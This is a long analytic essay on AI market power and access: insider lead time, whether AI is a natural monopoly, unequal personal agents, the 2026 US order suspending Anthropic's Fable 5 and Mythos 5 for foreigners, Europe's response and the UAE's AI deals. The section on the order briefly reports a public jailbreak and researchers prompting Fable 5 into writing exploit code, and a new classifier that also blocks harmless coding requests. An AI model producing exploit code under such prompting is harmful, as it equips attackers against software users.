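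This is a good reason, and outsiders benefit too when a partner repairs a browser or operating system they use. But the repairs have been slow. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine. Meanwhile, a bank inside the programme can search its own systems for weaknesses with a tool that a smaller competitor can't get.

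Even before Glasswing, some developers gave favoured customers early access to their models. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. They suggest requiring AI developers to treat similar customers alike, as public utilities must. If that rule were applied strictly to a dangerous model, the developer would have to supply either too many customers or none. It would probably work better to require developers to publish their criteria for access and admit any customer who meets them.

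Developers' own staff have the earliest access. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one. Suppose the leader's model speeds up its research by 50% and a follower's older model speeds up its research by 25%. In one year the leader makes 18 months' worth of ordinary progress and the follower makes 15, so the leader pulls ahead by three months' worth. The loop weakens if each advance is harder to find than the last, or if followers can copy the results.

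AI already does a good deal of this research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Open-weight models have not fallen steadily further behind, which suggests that the loop has been weak or that imitation has offset it. However, Raschka's figures would not show a growing lead that companies kept private.

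In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the filters for a future model took 90 days, Anthropic's researchers could start using it on day 15 and the public on day 91, a 76-day lead for insiders. The pause protects the public from misuse and also lengthens that lead. It would be a poor way to seek an advantage, though, because Anthropic gives up sales while its rivals can keep releasing models.

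### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

How much any of this matters depends on how many suppliers renters can choose from. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than several firms could. In symbols, with $C$ for cost and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for the amounts that two firms would produce,

$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, however many people use it, but a second developer has to pay a similar cost to train its own. Korinek and Vipra add that a single model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so one training run can serve many industries. They cite an estimate by Cottier that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, and argue that such growth reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support.

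Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They suggest that GPT-5 might have cost about $1 billion to train, that running ChatGPT costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and that OpenAI expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025. After running costs, that leaves about $8 billion a year. If OpenAI's revenue were the whole market, and competition did not push prices down, the remainder could pay for eight developers to each do a training run like GPT-5's.

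The market could keep supporting eight developers only if it grew as fast as the cost of training. If training costs tripled every year and the money left over only doubled, the market could support five developers after one year, three after two and two after three. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. Goldstein and Salib's cost figure is also too low for this estimate, because it leaves out staff and failed experiments. They attribute the developers' current losses to investment in research and growth, but much of that spending looks permanent, because a developer that stopped investing would have an outdated product within months.

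Goldstein and Salib's argument about imitation is stronger. The cost of training a model of given ability has halved about every eight months, so a follower who waits $t$ months pays a fraction $2^{-t/8}$ of the original cost. That is still 59% after six months, but 16% after 21 months, roughly the time between GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, so the trend implies a cost of about $16 million for V3, which was the better model. DeepSeek reported just over $5 million, excluding earlier research. Followers can also save by aiming for slightly lower performance, because the last gains take an enormous amount of extra compute.

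The two papers disagree less about data from users. Korinek and Vipra think such data helps a popular model improve but is not the main source of progress. Goldstein and Salib call it nearly irrelevant, because developers now improve models mostly by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers. Cursor may be a counterexample. According to 鲍, Musk said that Grok had improved markedly after training on a lot of Cursor data. Musk was about to buy Cursor, so he had a reason to praise it, but records of programmers correcting an AI's code are obvious training data.

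The number of leading developers does not clearly support either side. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed it. Users comparing answers then preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth only 58% of the time. By October 2026 Epoch AI's index had three companies at or near the top. Huge investment has not enlarged the leading group, but no single company has taken a clear lead.

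Prices are more consistent with competition than with monopoly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model, then $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that competition was pushing prices down close to the cost of running the models. Customers' bills can still rise, because an agent working on a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

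Open-weight models also limit what owners can charge. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags by about three months and Amazon's Ergo by about six, which fits Goldstein and Salib's estimate of about six months or less. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

Whether Ergo saves money depends on what failures cost. Suppose a task costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo, and a failure costs $x$ dollars of a programmer's time. The expected cost is $1 + 0.15x$ with Opus and $0.10 + 0.35x$ with Ergo. Opus is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs more than $4.50, which is only a few minutes of a programmer's pay. This helps explain why businesses keep paying for the best model when a model a few months older is nearly free.

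If software can check the answers, though, a business can try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. That costs $0.10 + 0.35 \times \$1 = \$0.45$ per task, less than half the price of using Opus for everything. Customers who can do this have bargaining power over the owners of the best models, and they keep a usable model if a supplier cuts them off. But a published model protects them only while it stays good enough, and Moonshot and Amazon decide each time whether to publish the next one.

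Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but fierce competition holds their profit to 1% of it and nearly all the benefit goes to others. They admit that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture that benefit, and their argument covers only models, not chips or cloud computing. They are answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who look at the whole chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* and call parts of it monopolistic or oligopolistic. Both views can be right. Renters have a decent choice of models today, but almost all of those models run on hardware from a few companies, and Cursor's search for independence ended with one of the largest owners of that hardware.

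### When people's agents are unequal

Individuals also rent AI, increasingly as agents that can search, apply, book and bargain for them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have fewer or worse agents than others, or none. They argue that this differs from unequal access to older technology because having many agents is more like having a staff than a tool, and because agents can compete directly against one another.

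People without AI agents could end up worse off in absolute terms solely because other people have them. Suppose job seekers each send 10 applications a week and 2% of applications lead to an interview, so everyone gets an interview about every five weeks. Then nearly everyone gets an agent that sends 200 applications a week. If the number of interviews stays the same and employers choose at random, only 0.1% of applications now lead to an interview. People with agents still get an interview about every five weeks, but someone without an agent, still sending 10 applications a week, waits nearly two years.

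Suppose a worker would accept a job for $50,000 and the employer would pay up to $60,000. With equally good agents, they might settle halfway, at $55,000. If the employer's agent is better and she gets only 30% of the difference, her salary is $53,000. But if her agents have also found her another job at $57,000, she won't accept less than that, and 30% of the remaining $3,000 brings her salary to $57,900. Here, having enough agents to find a second offer is worth more to her than one excellent negotiator. The employer also has an advantage, since its agents may hold thousands of these negotiations a year and learn what people will accept.

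Experiments so far support parts of this account. In *The automated but risky game*, a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that Sharp and colleagues cite, language models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. This was a simulation in which nobody could stop to ask a friend for advice, so the gaps may be smaller in real markets.

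Equal access does not guarantee equal results either. In a field experiment, Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. It had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well appeared to gain about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Several studies inside companies found instead that AI helped less experienced staff most. The results may differ because employees get fairly well-defined tasks, whereas business owners have to judge which advice to follow. Sharp and colleagues doubt that AI will still help less experienced staff most once agents do whole jobs by themselves.

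Sharp and colleagues report that extra agents help most on hard tasks, but that the gains shrink quickly when the agents are all alike. If a cheap agent becomes good enough for most purposes, paying for a better one will matter less. The researchers expect broad access to basic agents but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies have good commercial reasons to charge more for better reasoning or larger numbers of agents. People with few alternatives may depend on their agents most, and so suffer most when a supplier changes its terms. This is still largely a forecast, because nobody has measured how agents are distributed by income or how much a premium agent benefits its user.

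One possible remedy is "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an adequate agent, either from the government or through a subsidy. That would bring the job seeker without an agent back to one interview every five weeks. It would not help her much in the salary negotiation if the employer could still afford a better agent. Limiting each person to 10 applications per week would curb the flood of applications just as well as giving everyone a free agent, and would cost much less.

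## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two American models

In 2025 Anthropic chose to cut off Windsurf. A year later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two most capable models, and the company ended up switching them off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. They tested how secure access is when someone else can withdraw it, and whether a company that owns a model can resist its own government.

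### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 June a well-known figure posted a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, on the social network X.

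Something other than that post may have alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the company's main investors. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire,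 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

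Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which Anthropic passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised government evaluators expanded early access to important new models and a share of its compute for testing and research. Some of these promises extended work it was already doing. But by Dahl's definition, the government had clearly exercised power, because Anthropic changed a product it had thought safe enough to sell.

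### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. This time Lutnick relied on a power, granted by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, an export control expert told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

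Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so an export rule could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco. It is much less clear that typing a question into a model on an American server counts as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers what the government could have been controlling. The easiest case is the model's weights, which are plainly technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request, so a control on them would restrict only the company's foreign staff. Certain outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as technology, but that would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs.

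The remaining possibility is remote use itself, which export rules have traditionally not covered. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already apply to it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models in its licence requirement but did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible.

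The strength of the legal argument hardly mattered to customers, because even if a court had struck the order down a year later, they would have gone without the models until then.

### The case for the order and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller defence. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak worked, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

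In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless), an export lawyer sets out the principle behind this: if officials think foreigners may be getting dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good principle for anything that cannot be undone.

Anthropic disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company thought that a general standard of recalling models over something so narrow would halt new releases by every leading developer. It later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies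 such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The dispute is about how much safer the order made anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown cost $1 billion in lost work and that a serious cyberattack would cost $50 billion. The order was then worth its cost only if it cut the chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points. An official who had seen only Amazon's report on the evening of 12 June could reasonably have believed that it did. But if Chinese military intelligence could get the same help from Kimi, the order barely reduced the chance of an attack, even if the capability was very dangerous.

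Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Even so, repeating one demonstration on a few rival models should take days at most, and the government had its own testing centre. By Anthropic's account, researchers there agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A pause of a few days therefore looks defensible, but the two weeks that followed look much less so. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. A review might have caught these problems early.

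### Who lost access and what they had instead

Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they had it for only three days, from Tuesday to Friday. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). They had, but a hospital can hardly have come to depend on the model in three days. The businesses most likely to be disrupted were those whose software automatically adopts the newest model. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that these businesses could face interruptions even if all their staff were American.

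Everyone else had decent substitutes. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and OpenAI still sold GPT-5.5. Executives at large European companies told Marchandon, in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, that they had already spread their risk. Siemens used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault and the telecoms company Orange also used several suppliers. Orange could run open-weight models on its own machines, where no foreign government could switch them off. The order probably left most users with a slightly worse model for 18 days.

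Security teams lost more, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their access also depended more on nationality. Tech Policy Press reported that the partial approval of 26 June covered listed American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners and some of its American ones. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a British company in the same programme could not.

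Foreign researchers seem to have had some bargaining power that foreign customers lacked. Rozenshtein points out that barring the researchers could keep the people needed to fix the safeguards from working on the model, and would over time drive talent away from American laboratories. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged Europe to recruit engineers while it had the chance.

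Anthropic was in a very different position from its customers. It kept the weights, and the order still allowed its American staff to use and improve the models. Its technical staff met officials almost every day. Customers had nobody to negotiate with and no way of knowing whether the shutdown would last a week or a year. American customers were at first as powerless as foreign ones, so people were exposed mostly because they rented the model, and their nationality mattered only later.

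### How Europe responded

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected mildly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She called for the swift adoption of a package of laws to make Europe less dependent on American and Asian technology (AFP, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

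The Commission had presented that package on 3 June, before the order. It aims for €422 billion (about $490 billion) of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. That is $49 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of what the AI industry now spends on buildings and equipment. Nolan reports that the Commission had not decided who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

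France was quicker to announce plans. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would replace data-analysis tools from the American company Palantir with those of a French firm, ChapsVision. Euronews (2026) reported that he did not want France to depend on partners who could cut off its access to AI. He also promised €655 million for French AI and an assistant for about a million civil servants, built on models from Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, according to Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir*.

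The order made this announcement timely but probably did not cause it. France had picked ChapsVision through a partnership that began in 2022, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency had chosen the same company in May, according to SOFX. The switch will probably take several years, and Palantir maintained that its contract, renewed in late 2025, remained fully in force, according to Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. ChapsVision told Reuters that it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Mistral and Qwen. Switching to a French supplier does not end dependence on American companies if that supplier uses American models, although ChapsVision at least has alternatives ready.

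German and French research institutes were about to sign an agreement on a joint AI centre, due to start work by the end of the year (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, researchers disagreed about whether Europe should try to compete. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

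Röttger is probably right about the next few years, given how little compute Europe has. But a contract with Anthropic would have been useless on 12 June, because the company had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. Only something the US government wanted to keep, such as access to European markets or equipment, could have protected those customers. Trade threats are therefore the important part of Röttger's proposal, but also the part most likely to start a wider dispute.

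European companies also had a financial reason to stay with American suppliers. European cloud services can cost up to 40% more, according to a Capgemini executive cited in eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*. A firm that now pays €1 million a year might pay €400,000 more after switching. If it expected one 18-day outage every five years, switching would be worthwhile only if each day of outage cost it more than about €110,000. An intelligence service or an army has to plan for a cutoff during a crisis, which could do far more damage, so it makes sense that governments are more willing than businesses to pay extra.

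### OpenAI's restrictions

Soon afterwards, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, this time without a formal order. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

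About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, and that it objected publicly that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". After further testing, the administration cleared a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the favoured customers had a 13-day head start.

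After a government has used a power once, it can often get what it wants just by asking. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best product within hours, so it knew what refusing might lead to.

The restrictions on OpenAI weaken some observers' suspicion that the June order was revenge against Anthropic, because the government gets on with OpenAI and restricted it for similar reasons. They suspected this because President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The restrictions don't remove the suspicion, though, because the government sent OpenAI a polite request before its launch but threatened Anthropic with prosecution after a launch.

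### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US government had already fought over who decides what a model may do. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which put it on a national security blacklist. Trump ordered the government to cancel all contracts with Anthropic, according to Deutsche Welle's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026). Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious, and in June Anthropic was still challenging it in court.

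In that dispute, the government could stop buying from Anthropic and discourage others from doing so, but Anthropic gave up the business rather than drop its conditions. By contrast, it complied with the June order the same evening. The American government can block a use of AI much more easily than it can compel one. A company can obey a ban just by ceasing to supply a product, but to make a model serve purposes its developer rejects, a government needs either the cooperation of the developer's staff or the weights and people who can work with them.

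After the Pentagon dispute, a German politician from the Social Democratic Party suggested inviting Anthropic to Europe. The June order makes such a move look harder than it did in March. The weights are the part of a model that export law most clearly covers, so the US government could probably require a licence to take them abroad. Anthropic also depends on American cloud providers for its chips.

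Anthropic had some power of its own. It kept earning money from its other models throughout the dispute, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle. Both sides compromised, although only the government could have ended the dispute alone.

### What remained by December

The commercial damage faded quickly. According to Raschka, Anthropic was already selling a newer version, Fable 5.1, at the start of September. Anthropic's value rose by over half a trillion dollars between its June filing and its November listing, so investors evidently did not see another shutdown as a serious threat to its profits.

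The government's power outlasted the licence requirement, which Lutnick withdrew without conceding that he had lacked the authority to impose it. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government voluntary early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. It also gave officials until August to set up a classified process for deciding which models need special scrutiny. A regular process should be less arbitrary than a requirement imposed by letter on a Friday evening, but foreign users would still depend on decisions in which they have no vote. In November new American rules on chips put cloud companies in south-east Asia in much the same position.

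European alternatives had barely begun to appear. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American AI, IAPP reported. In October, the companies at or near the frontier were still all American. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, one of the experts quoted by The Decoder, said that Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity to change this.

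During the 18-day cutoff, users lost a model they had barely started using, kept its predecessor and then got the new one back, so the episode does not show that Europe is helplessly dependent. The order is strong evidence that Washington can cut foreigners off within hours, but weak evidence about how much a long cutoff would hurt. Geiping worries that a shutdown could seriously damage the European economy if it came in a later dispute, after companies have built their daily work around strong AI. The damage would depend on how good the remaining models are and how quickly businesses could move their work to them, and three days with Fable 5 were too few to find out.

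## The United Arab Emirates, which bought in, and countries that cannot

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was buying part of American AI while European governments debated how to depend less on it. The UAE is a federation of seven Gulf monarchies with about 11 million residents, most of them foreigners. Its developers publish open-weight models such as Falcon, but none of them is close to the frontier. The country has plenty of energy, and the state funds of Abu Dhabi, its richest emirate, hold well over $1 trillion.

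### The 2025 agreement and the Stargate campus

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a preliminary deal that year would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

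The UAE also promised "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, a commitment it reaffirmed in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion. If each of the other four gigawatts costs as much and matching means dollar for dollar, the full plan would come to about $150 billion in each country, though American partners would presumably pay for some of the UAE portion.

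G42, the Emirati AI company in charge of the campus, answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned capacity and less than Huawei's campus at Horinger can draw, but Nvidia's chips do much more computing per watt, so the two buildings may well have more compute.

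Press reports in 2025 put G42's share of the imported chips at about a fifth, with the rest going to American companies, and Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the best models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE would then be exporting its energy as computing. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours. That fits an estimate, reported by Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, that the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now.

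The UAE's data centres are also vulnerable to military attack. In March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now plan to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The campus is near an air base that hosts American troops, so the partnership with the United States that supplies the chips may also make them a target.

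### MGX's stakes in rival laboratories

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund with G42 among its founding partners, buys stakes in AI companies that the UAE could not build. According to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. It bought more Anthropic shares in the November listing. At the first day's close, its Anthropic stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

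Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at that price, so MGX must own at least 1.1% of it. Given the valuations at which MGX bought, it probably doesn't own much more than twice that. The stake is a valuable claim on profits, but it gives MGX almost no say over who may use Claude. MGX owns shares in three competing laboratories, so it profits whichever of them wins.

Abu Dhabi will not keep all of the profit. MGX's latest fund closed at $49 billion, raised from outside investors (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*), and those investors will take most of what it earns.

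MGX has more control over data centers. It and its partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. It also plans up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with a French state bank and Mistral, which will get priority access. Mistral may therefore rely less on American companies, though it would depend on Emirati money to do so.

### American rules on the UAE's chips

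In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023, it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including the UAE, and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. Officials worried that China would get chips through third countries. Mondaq reports that the requirement for these companies remains fully in force, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security restated it in May 2026.

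In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip exports worldwide and limited how many chips most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress there would be none, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

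In the meantime the UAE needed licences, and officials argued about granting them because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 largely ended that argument. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies can now import advanced AI chips without a licence, as can G42, its cloud company Core42, and the local operations of American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including other state-owned corporations and MGX, though BIS intends to review MGX's applications favourably.

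The two Emirati companies must reapply to keep their approval if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define this phrase. A few days after the rule appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). G42, the UAE's leading AI company, may therefore have to give up some Emirati ownership to keep its supply of chips.

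American critics think Washington conceded too much. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The US government cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its investment in the United States and its efforts to stop the diversion of technology. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered, but a country without money or military bases could have offered none of them.

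The July terms may not last either. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department completed another AI export rule in November.

### Which layers the UAE controls

| Layer | What the UAE has | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and buildings | Ownership and legal authority | Very little |
| Chips already installed | Possession of G42's share | Stop repairs, software updates and replacements |
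| New chips | Licence-free supply for approved buyers | Withdraw the approval |
| Frontier models | Access by contract | Order developers to cut off foreigners, as in June 2026 |
| Open-weight models | Copies of the files | Nothing that would work quickly |
| Shares in American companies | A claim on profits and a small vote | Freeze the shares or force a sale |

A ban on new chips would take effect slowly. If installed chips lose 30% of their value each year, as in Albrecht's illustration, G42's would still be worth about a third of their starting value after three years. An order to American cloud companies and model developers could take effect the same day, and those companies control most of the campus, according to the 2025 reports.

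The shares are probably the safest of the UAE's American assets. The United States changes its chip rules every few months, but it rarely seizes a friendly government's property, because that would scare off other foreign investors. So the UAE has bought a fairly secure claim on AI's income, though its supply of AI itself is much less secure. That may be a good bargain for a state that mainly wants to replace oil revenue.

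### The Compute North and the Compute South

Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined which chips the largest cloud companies offered in each country. In 2024 they called countries "Compute North" if they hosted the advanced chips suited to training models, and "Compute South" if they hosted only weaker chips, suited mainly to running models. Most countries hosted neither kind of chip. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the terms more loosely: "Compute North" for countries with priority access to chips and legal authority over them, and "Compute South" for countries that have to rent from abroad.

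An Oxford count published in 2025 found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. A government can tax and inspect the data centres it hosts and apply local law to them. But the table suggests that a host country can still lose access to a foreign company's machines when the company's home government intervenes.

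### India's compute, exports and models

India is the strongest of the countries that cannot buy in as the UAE did, so most of the others will have a harder time. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years, or less than $1 per person, for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing, models and training. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs about $2,700 per UAE resident, and MGX's paper gain on Anthropic alone is 16 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

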